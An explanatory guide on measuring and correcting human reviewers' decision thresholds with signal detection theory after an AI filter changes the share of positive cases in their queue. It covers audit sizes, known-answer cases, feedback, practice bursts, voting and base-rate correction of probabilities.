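The correction described earlier for rates of 0 or 1, which adds 0.5 to the hits and false alarms, is called the log-linear rule. The main alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases used to calculate the rate.

Hautus (1995) simulated both rules in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and it always underestimated d′, whereas the other rule could err either way. The log-linear rule's bias could still be large when the criterion was extreme. For an observer with a d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, 100 trials gave an average estimate of only 0.56. The log-linear rule also applies to every count, extreme or not, so it treats all reviewers and periods alike.

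Neither rule makes estimates from a small sample reliable. Take a reviewer who catches 12 of 12 positives and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Correcting the hit rate with the log-linear rule gives a c of −0.24. Replacing 12 hits with 11.9999, a convention examined in *The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996), gives −1.51. Dropping such reviewers from the analysis also introduces bias.

Miller suggests that 50 to 100 cases of each kind are probably enough to make the choice unimportant while d′ is below 3. Sample sizes should also match. When he simulated people with identical ability, some tested on 20 cases of each kind and others on 80, the smaller samples produced a significantly higher d′ in 8.8% of experiments instead of the expected 2.5%. Comparing a long baseline with only the first week after the filter is switched on could likewise make d′ seem to rise when it hasn't.

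Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman note that an analyst may need to pool data across sessions or observers to avoid zeros. Pooling one reviewer's data across weeks is safer than pooling data from different reviewers. If two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of 0.80 and the other has a c of −0.80, their pooled counts give a d′ of only 1.49.

### How many cases an audit needs

Miller gives a standard approximation for the sampling variance of a z-score:

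variance of z(rate) = rate × (1 − rate) / (N × h²)

Here h is the height of the standard bell curve at that z-score. The standard error of c is half the square root of the sum of the two variances. With 100 positives and a hit rate of 80%, the first variance is 0.0204. With 200 negatives and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the second is 0.0146. Their sum is 0.0350, which has a square root of 0.187, so the standard error of c is 0.094.

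A shift is the difference between two such measurements, so its standard error is larger, about 0.13. An auditor has at least an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level only if the shift is at least 2.8 times that standard error, or 0.37.

| Positives and negatives labelled in each period | Standard error of c | Detectable shift | As a share of the −1.45 in the running example |
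|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 36% |
| 100 and 200 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 26% |
| 200 and 400 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 400 and 800 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 13% |

An audit of 100 positives and 200 negatives is therefore barely large enough to detect a quarter of the best shift after a strong filter. It could not reliably detect half of the +0.69 shift that the content moderators needed, and it is far too small for the mammography filter. Even if the programme established the true status of all 29,009 mammograms that Mirai would have kept, in both periods, the smallest detectable shift would be about 0.13, or 70% of the best one. An operator with such a weak filter has less to gain from the adjustment and is unlikely to be able to measure it.

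If ten reviewers each had 100 positives and 200 negatives in each period, averaging their shifts would reduce the sampling error to about 0.04. Real differences between reviewers would add uncertainty to the average, and the auditor can estimate these differences from the spread of the ten shifts.

### Known-answer cases that are too easy

Some auditors avoid the labelling by placing cases with known answers in the queue. These cases often come from training material, which reviewers may recognise more readily than real cases. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested professional airport screeners on X-rays of bags. Half the prohibited items came from the airport's own training system and half were new. Screeners caught 79% of the familiar items and 58% of the new ones, with the same 9% false-alarm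 rate.

These rates give a c of 0.27 for familiar items and 0.57 for new ones, although the screeners judged both in the same session. An auditor who took a baseline from real cases and then switched to training items would see c fall by 0.30 even though the screeners had not changed their threshold.

Known-answer cases can still measure a shift in the threshold if the auditor uses the same kind of case before and after. In other blocks, the researchers told screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The false-alarm rate rose to 25%, and the hit rate rose to 90% for familiar items and 71% for new ones. The criterion therefore moved by −0.57 on familiar items and −0.51 on new ones. These shifts are close, given how far apart the criterion levels were for the two kinds of item. The figures exclude 10 of the 31 screeners, who had hardly responded to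 the instruction.

### When the curves have different widths

The same experiment shows how a change in criterion can look like a loss of ability. When screeners became more lenient, their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 on familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 on new ones. Eye tracking showed no change in how often they looked at the item. Sterchi and colleagues attribute such drops to the unequal spread of the curves for positives and negatives. Positives vary more because some weapons are obvious and others are well hidden.

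A measure called dₐ allows for this:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

where s is the spread of the negatives divided by the spread of the positives. With s set to 0.6, dₐ barely changed when the screeners became more lenient. Confidence ratings from another 122 screeners put s at about 0.5. The researchers recommend reporting dₐ with that value alongside d′ when nobody has measured s, though they warn that it may not suit every task.

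Review software rarely collects confidence ratings, but it usually logs how long each decision took. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, treated faster answers as a sign of stronger evidence and used response times to estimate the widths of the two evidence distributions. Across 11 sets of laboratory data, dₐ averaged 1.36 from response times and 1.43 from confidence ratings, while the ordinary d′ averaged 1.85. The ordinary d′ overstated sensitivity most for people with strict criteria. The method may work less well in a queue where some cases take longer to read than others.

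The formula for the best shift also assumes equal widths, so the share of the best shift is only approximate when s is far from 1.

### When the filter changes d′

If a filter leaves harder cases, it becomes unclear what "the same criterion" means. Suppose a reviewer's d′ falls from 2 to 1.15 and c was 0.80 before the filter. Then c stays at 0.80 if the reviewer holds c constant, rises to 1.2 if they keep the same false-alarm rate, and rises to 1.4 if they keep requiring the same likelihood ratio. Dusoir (1975), in *Treatments of bias in detection and recognition models*, reviewed proposals about which quantity of this kind people hold constant when a task gets harder, and found none with adequate support.

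The silent baseline avoids most of this difficulty, because d′ should then be similar in both periods. A second check is to mix the same set of known-answer cases into the queue before and after the filter is switched on.

### Reading the results

The base rate alone is unlikely to change d′. Some studies of visual search do find a change, but Caruso and colleagues think it more likely reflects other features of the task. The table assumes that the baseline was measured on cases like those now in the queue.

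| Result | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| c moves, d′ stays the same | Reviewers now require a different amount of evidence | The share of the best shift, with its margin of error |
| Neither moves | Reviewers have not adjusted, or the sample is too small to show it | The smallest shift the sample could detect |
| d′ falls, c stays the same | The cases have become harder, or reviewers are less careful | Performance on a fixed set of known-answer cases |
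| d′ rises, c stays the same | The cases have become easier, or reviewers have more time for each | The same fixed set, and time per case |
| c becomes more lenient, d′ falls | Unequal curves, an unsteady criterion, or flags given without looking | dₐ, and whether repeated cases get the same verdict |
| c becomes stricter, d′ falls | Subtler positives, or searches that stop too early | Time per case, and misses among obvious positives |

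When c becomes more lenient and d′ falls, dₐ can rule out a lowered criterion as the only cause. In the earlier example, reviewers who flagged one case in five without looking had an apparent d′ of 1.16 instead of 2. With s at 0.6, their dₐ would also fall, from 1.55 to 1.05. If they had only lowered their criterion on curves of those widths, dₐ would have stayed at 1.55.

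## Moving the threshold closer to the target

If an audit shows that reviewers have moved their criterion much less than they should, the operator can try measures ranging from a one-line announcement to software that adjusts their answers. Psychologists developed most of these measures to stop people missing rare targets, so they make people more lenient. That is the right direction when a filter makes positives more common, as in the running example, where the criterion should fall from 0.80 to −0.65. When a filter makes positives rarer, for example by deleting forbidden posts, the same measures would move moderators' criterion in the wrong direction. The operator would then need reversed versions, such as practice on cases with few positives.

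Some simple interventions are probably not worth trying. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed to reduce the effect of rarity on misses, including making people wait before answering, showing them half of the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out the parts they had not looked at.

### Announcing the new base rate

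Telling reviewers the new rate takes almost no effort and is worth doing. When researchers stated the base rate, people judging heights or dots shifted their threshold by roughly 15% to 80% of the optimal amount. In the running example, even the smallest of these shifts would cut the total cost of errors by nearly a fifth.

The largest shifts came from Zheng and colleagues' dots experiment, in which participants saw the likelihood on screen for every decision. An operator can do the same by showing a line beside each case, such as "About 15 in 100 cases in this queue are positive. Before the filter, it was 1 in 100." Someone has to update the line whenever the filter's cut-off or the incoming stream changes.

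If reviewers can state the correct share of positive cases but their criterion has hardly moved, repeating the announcement is unlikely to help. The operator could also tell them that a reviewer using the best criterion would flag about 45% of the queue, but reviewers can meet such a target by flagging cases at random, which lowers d′.

### Appeals and rewards

An operator can also remind reviewers why misses matter. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a tumour that the researchers had added. Before starting, 20 people read neutral facts about screening and another 20 read a passage stressing the harm of wrong diagnoses and the chance to help save lives. The second group missed fewer tumours and took longer to decide that a mammogram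 was clear, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Their criterion was more lenient, though the statistical evidence for this was weak.

Signing a pledge to do one's best had less consistent effects. It reduced misses when people searched for a letter T among Ls, but made no difference with mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people looking for cancer may already be motivated. The same could be true of professional reviewers, so a pledge may help them less than it helped the volunteers who searched for letters.

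Rewards are a more direct way to change how people weigh errors. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people searched for any of three targets that appeared at different rates, earning points towards a lottery. Participants found the rarest targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned more points, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which higher rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two others with contradictory results.

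An operator would have to state absurdly high costs to make up for reviewers' poor response to the base rate. When rewards changed, Zheng and colleagues' participants shifted their threshold only 28% to 41% as far as they should have. Suppose reviewers have made half the best shift after the filter, and make 35% of the best shift when stated costs change. To close the remaining gap, the operator would have to multiply the stated cost of a miss by about 62, telling reviewers that one miss is as bad as 1,240 false alarms.

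Paying reviewers according to the true costs also gives them little reason to examine each case. Suppose each hit earns 20 cents and each false alarm loses one cent. On the queue in the running example, a reviewer at the best criterion would earn about $153, while one who flagged every case without looking would earn about $131, or 85% as much. The rewards have therefore failed if reviewers flag more cases but spend less time on each and their d′ falls.

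### Feedback on every case

Feedback on each case takes more work because someone has to determine the correct answer. It can shift the threshold when reviewers would otherwise leave it unchanged, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with blast cells. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result for road hazards, where people became stricter about rare ones only when they received feedback.

Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong shows reviewers how common positives are, but not how much harm each error does. In the running example, a criterion of 0.85 produces the fewest errors in the filtered queue, while a criterion of −0.65 does the least harm. Reviewers who start at 0.80 and try to reduce the errors they see would have no reason to become more lenient. In Kantner and colleagues' study, feedback made students on an imaginary security patrol miss more suspicious people.

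The feedback should therefore show how serious each error is, for example by deducting 20 points for a miss and one for a false alarm. Bohil and Maddox's experiments suggest also comparing the reviewer's score with what an ideal decision-maker would have earned from the same evidence. If reviewers make fewer errors but lose no fewer points, they are learning to reduce the number of errors rather than their total seriousness.

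### Short bursts of practice

An operator who cannot give reviewers feedback on the whole queue can give it in short practice sessions. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), the only one that increased detection was bursts of practice with many targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

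*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people practised on 300 X-rays of luggage, half with a target, and then searched 1,000 bags, only 2% of which had one. They received no feedback on the 1,000 bags, but the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half with a target, and gave feedback on every answer in the bursts. The share of targets people missed was no higher among the 1,000 bags than during the bursts. Their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly moved their criterion.

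Wolfe and colleagues later tried this with newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags. The fourth set had many banned items and the others had few. The screeners found a larger share of the items in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. d′ also rose in this experiment and in a similar one with people who screen cervical cells. Chen and Howe suggest that such bursts of targets improve d′ only in tasks where rarity had reduced it.

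The bursts in the 2007 experiment added 400 bags to every 1,000, which is more than most organisations could add. Smaller additions can also help. Becker and colleagues inserted one block of 50 practice displays, half with a target, among 250 displays in which targets were rare. People found more of the rare targets, and false alarms remained at about 2% or less.

It is unclear how often reviewers would need a burst of practice. Chen and Howe write that the effect wears off within a few dozen cases, but in Wolfe's melanoma experiment, a modest effect lasted for hours or days. An operator can compare hit and false-alarm rates soon after a burst with those later in the shift, combining data from many bursts to get enough cases. If the later rates match those from before the practice, the benefit is wearing off too quickly.

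### Exaggerated or false feedback

An easier way to make reviewers more lenient is to tell them they miss more targets than they do. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, in which people searched for a letter and earned points for correct answers. On 20% of the displays without a target, the feedback falsely indicated that there had been one. People missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms.

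Kunar and colleagues gave people false summaries of their performance, without using points. Sixty people searched mammograms, 4% of which showed a tumour. After each of four blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group became more lenient, missing fewer tumours and raising more false alarms than a group that received no feedback, with no reliable change in d′. A third group, who read that they were missing only about 16%, did no better or worse than the no-feedback group.

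The researchers then tried to reduce both kinds of error by also claiming that people raised too many false alarms. Instead, people raised more false alarms than a group that received no feedback, and their misses did not fall reliably. Being told that they made too many of both errors gave people no clear direction in which to move their threshold.

False feedback deceives reviewers, which would give them a reason to distrust every later figure, including the announced base rate. The deception might be defensible if it were the only way to find more cancers, but it may not be possible. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra cases they had added because, they wrote, nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. False feedback also gives reviewers no signal to stop becoming more lenient, since an invented miss rate stays high however lenient they become.

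In a filtered queue, the true miss rate can be as alarming as an invented one. Reviewers in the running example who keep their old criterion of 0.80 miss 42% of the positives, slightly more than the average figure that Kunar and colleagues invented. An operator with a sample of cases with known answers can tell reviewers this, and add that they would miss only 5% at the best criterion. As reviewers become more lenient, the reported miss rate falls and they feel less pressure to shift further. Kunar and colleagues did not compare true and false figures, so true feedback might work less well, but it is the one to try first. Reviewers have shifted too far if they raise false alarms on more than 36% of negatives, the rate expected at the best criterion in this example.

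### Adding known positives to the queue

An operator can mix known positives into the ordinary queue instead of setting aside time for practice. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Airports use it mainly for training and monitoring, but the added images also make threats seem more common.

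Becker and colleagues asked people to search for a T among Ls. They scattered 50 displays that always contained the T, with feedback, among 250 others, 10% of which contained it. The 50 displays increased detection of the rare targets about as much as a single block of practice did. A later experiment without feedback suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common.

The added cases have to resemble the positives that reviewers might miss. In another experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When all the added targets were of one kind, people found more of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking suggested that the added cases drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the frequent target, but did not make them readier to accept a shape once they had looked at it. So in tasks with a lot of searching, extra positives may reduce misses without moving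 the criterion. The operator should choose the added positives from cases the filter has passed, because reviewers could learn to look for the wrong thing from a training library of obvious examples.

Chen and Howe asked whether such cases, which they call catch trials, could replace a second reader in breast screening. In the ordinary arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Two more people could check anything the first person flagged. The searchers knew about the extra images and received feedback on them, but the checkers saw none of them and received no feedback.

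With letters as targets, the analysis gave odds of about 11 to 1 that catch trials made people more lenient, but only about 3 to 1 that they improved d′. People also took longer to decide that an image had no target, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 seconds in the ordinary arrangement. A second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits and false alarms both rose, and d′ was about the same in both arrangements. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. The result is more encouraging for an operator who only wants to move the criterion, because it moved even though people knew why the extra cases were there.

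The number of added positives needed depends on how far reviewers fall short of the shift that their experienced base rate calls for. In the running example, suppose they make three-quarters of that shift. The operator could bring them to the best criterion by adding about 1,460 known positives to the 5,850 cases in the queue, which would raise the experienced rate from 15.4% to 32%. If they make only half the shift, the experienced rate would have to reach 77%, which would take about 15,300 extra positives. Adding positives is therefore practical only when the shortfall is small. If the first few hundred added positives don't change c on the real cases, adding more is unlikely to be worthwhile.

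### A field experiment on feedback and probabilities

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues tested several of these ideas together on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 annotators judged whether white blood cells were blast cells. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed blast cells. Annotators received feedback on the remaining third, which had known answers and determined who won prizes.

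Blast cells appeared in 20% of the known-answer images for half the groups and in 50% for the other half. The higher rate raised the share of blast cells among all the images an annotator saw from 20% to 30%. Within each half, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability. A scoring rule rewarded probabilities that matched the truth.

Annotators with balanced feedback missed fewer blast cells in the ordinary work and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This happened both when they answered yes or no and when they gave probabilities. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a queue with four negatives for every positive calls for a fairly strict criterion, and one that equalizes the error rates would be too lenient.

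Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards. They fitted an adjustment to each person's answers on the known-answer images, then applied it to that person's other answers. They also averaged nine people's adjusted answers for each image and fitted a second adjustment to the averages. The table gives the results for ordinary work when 20% of the feedback cases were positive, with any probability above 50% counted as a "yes".

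| Who judged each image | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes-or-no or unadjusted probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, individually adjusted probability | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, average of individually adjusted probabilities | about 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, average adjusted again for the whole group | about 9% | about 3% |

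Adjusting individuals probably reduced the total number of errors, even though misses rose to about 60%. Using the middle of each range, 1,000 images would produce about 175 errors before the adjustment and 144 after it. A cut-off of 50% on an accurate probability produces the fewest errors, and when positives are rare it does so by missing many of them. An organisation that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything above 4.8%.

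Individual adjustments can also be unreliable because there may be very little data on each person's habits. An annotator who labeled the minimum of 200 images saw only about 67 with known answers, about 13 of them positive.

The group adjustment worked much better because it corrected averages that were far too low. Among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters actually showed blast cells. Averaging can understate the chance when people have independent evidence. For example, if 20% of images are positive, someone who reports 35% has seen evidence that slightly more than doubles the odds. Two people with independent evidence of that strength should together put the chance at 54%, but the average of their answers is still 35%.

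Part of the fall to 9% therefore came from combining nine people's evidence properly, so an operator with one reviewer per case should not expect the same gain. The experiment also tested only one task, on people who had chosen to compete. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of cases for feedback, with a base rate the operator can choose, and a separate set to monitor performance, with the same base rate as the real work.

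### When voting makes a shared error worse

Many organisations would instead add more reviewers and take a majority vote. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, but it can reinforce a mistake that most of them share. Epping and colleagues showed this by reanalysing Trueblood and colleagues' experiments with blast cells. When students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed an even larger share. When 90% of the cells were blasts, voting increased false alarms.

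If each person finds a positive with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three finds it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is less than p whenever p is below one half. The effects on hard cases are larger than the average suggests. If 70% of people would miss a cell, a majority of seven would miss it 87% of the time.

Reviewers in the running example who stay at 0.80 miss 42% of positives, so a majority vote among three would reduce misses only to 38%. If two reviewers instead judged every case and either could flag it, misses would fall to 18% and false alarms would rise from 4% to 7%. The total cost would drop from 7,750 to about 3,540, less than if a single reviewer made half the optimal threshold shift.

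That estimate assumes that the two reviewers make errors independently, and adding a second reader doubles the work. Researchers disagree about how much a second reader helps with rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments as evidence that a second reader reduces misses, while Becker and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that it does not. Chen and Howe note that when one person in those experiments missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. An operator can check whether a second reader helps by measuring the share of known positives that both reviewers miss. If that share is close to a single reviewer's miss rate, the second reader adds little.

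### Correcting the answers instead of the reviewers

The operator can also ask reviewers a different question, so that they no longer have to decide where to set the threshold. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search*, Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the effect of rarity. But as Becker and colleagues point out, the method produces something like a false alarm in every display without a target. When other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item was the target, the effect returned.

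Asking for a probability is more useful because software can correct it for the base rate. Suppose a reviewer assumes that a share a of the queue is positive, when the true share is p. The odds a reviewer reports are the odds of the assumed base rate multiplied by the strength of the evidence. The correct odds multiply the same evidence by the odds of the true base rate. Dividing one by the other removes the evidence, which leaves

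correct odds = reported odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [a/(1 − a)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

correct log odds = reported log odds + ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[a/(1 − a)]

In the running example, p is 15.4%, so the true odds are 2 to 11, or 0.18. If a reviewer assumes 30%, which is odds of 0.43, the software should multiply the reviewer's reported odds by 0.18 ÷ 0.43, or 0.42. This changes a reported probability of 50%, which is odds of 1, to odds of 0.42, or a probability of about 30%.

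| Reviewer reports | Corrected, if the reviewer assumes 1% | Corrected, if the reviewer assumes 30% | Corrected, if the reviewer assumes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 86% | 12% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| 75% | 98% | 56% | 35% |
| Report at which to flag, if a miss costs 20 times as much | 0.3% | 10.5% | 22% |

If reviewers' probabilities are otherwise accurate, applying the cut-off in the bottom row has the same effect as using the best criterion of −0.65. The total cost would then be 2,690 without reviewers changing anything. This could also help with reviewers who refuse to flag a case without visible signs, since they only have to describe the evidence.

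The correction depends heavily on the rate reviewers assume. A reported 10% could mean anything from 2% to 67%, so the operator has to find out what that rate is. The operator can start by asking reviewers, but people may not use the rate they state. The first column is also hard to use in practice, because few people can reliably tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.1% one. The operator could ask reviewers to judge each case as if half the queue were positive, which would put the cut-off at a more manageable 22%, but would need to test whether they can do this consistently.

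It is safer to estimate the correction from cases with known answers, as Epping and colleagues did. They multiplied the reported log odds by α and added β. The base-rate correction is the special case in which α is 1 and β is the difference between the true and assumed log odds, or −0.86 for the reviewer who assumes 30%. An α below 1 pulls extreme answers towards 50%, which helps if reviewers overestimate the strength of the evidence.

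The known-answer cases used to estimate α and β should come from the filtered queue and have the same base rate as the queue. If half of these cases are positive but only 15.4% of those in the queue are, the fitted adjustment will produce probabilities suited to a base rate of 50%. The operator then has to add ln(2/11), or −1.70, to each corrected log-odds value.

Combining the correction with an announcement of the base rate can make the corrected probabilities less accurate. If reviewers learn that the rate is 15.4% and start using it, their reported 50% will already be correct, and software that still lowers it to 30% will adjust for the base rate twice. The operator has to re-estimate the correction after any announcement, training or change to the filter. The correction has failed if cases with a corrected probability of about 30% turn out to be positive much more or less often than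 that.

### Choosing among the measures

An operator whose reviewers get no routine feedback could proceed as follows:

1. Show the current base rate and the cost of each kind of error beside every case.
2. Label a random sample of cases, including ones that reviewers passed, and compare c and d′ with the silent baseline.
3. If c is still well short of the target and d′ is unchanged, tell reviewers their true miss and false-alarm rates and what these would be at the best criterion.
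4. If the next sample shows little movement, ask for probabilities and use the labelled cases to estimate one correction for the whole team.

An operator who can give feedback should also begin with the announcement, then:

1. Mix known-answer cases into the queue, choosing them from cases the filter has passed, and score the answers by their cost.
2. If reviewers remain too strict, raise the share of positives among these cases, or lower it if they remain too lenient. Use a short burst of practice if scattered cases would take too long.
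3. Keep a separate set of cases for measuring c and d′, with the queue's true base rate and no feedback.
4. If the gap is still large, ask for probabilities and fit the correction to the known-answer cases.

The operator should make one change at a time, because otherwise an audit cannot show which change worked. After each change, the operator should check that d′ has not fallen. In the running example, the operator can reasonably stop once reviewers have shifted their threshold by three-quarters of the optimal amount, because the remaining shift would save little and a typical audit could barely detect it.
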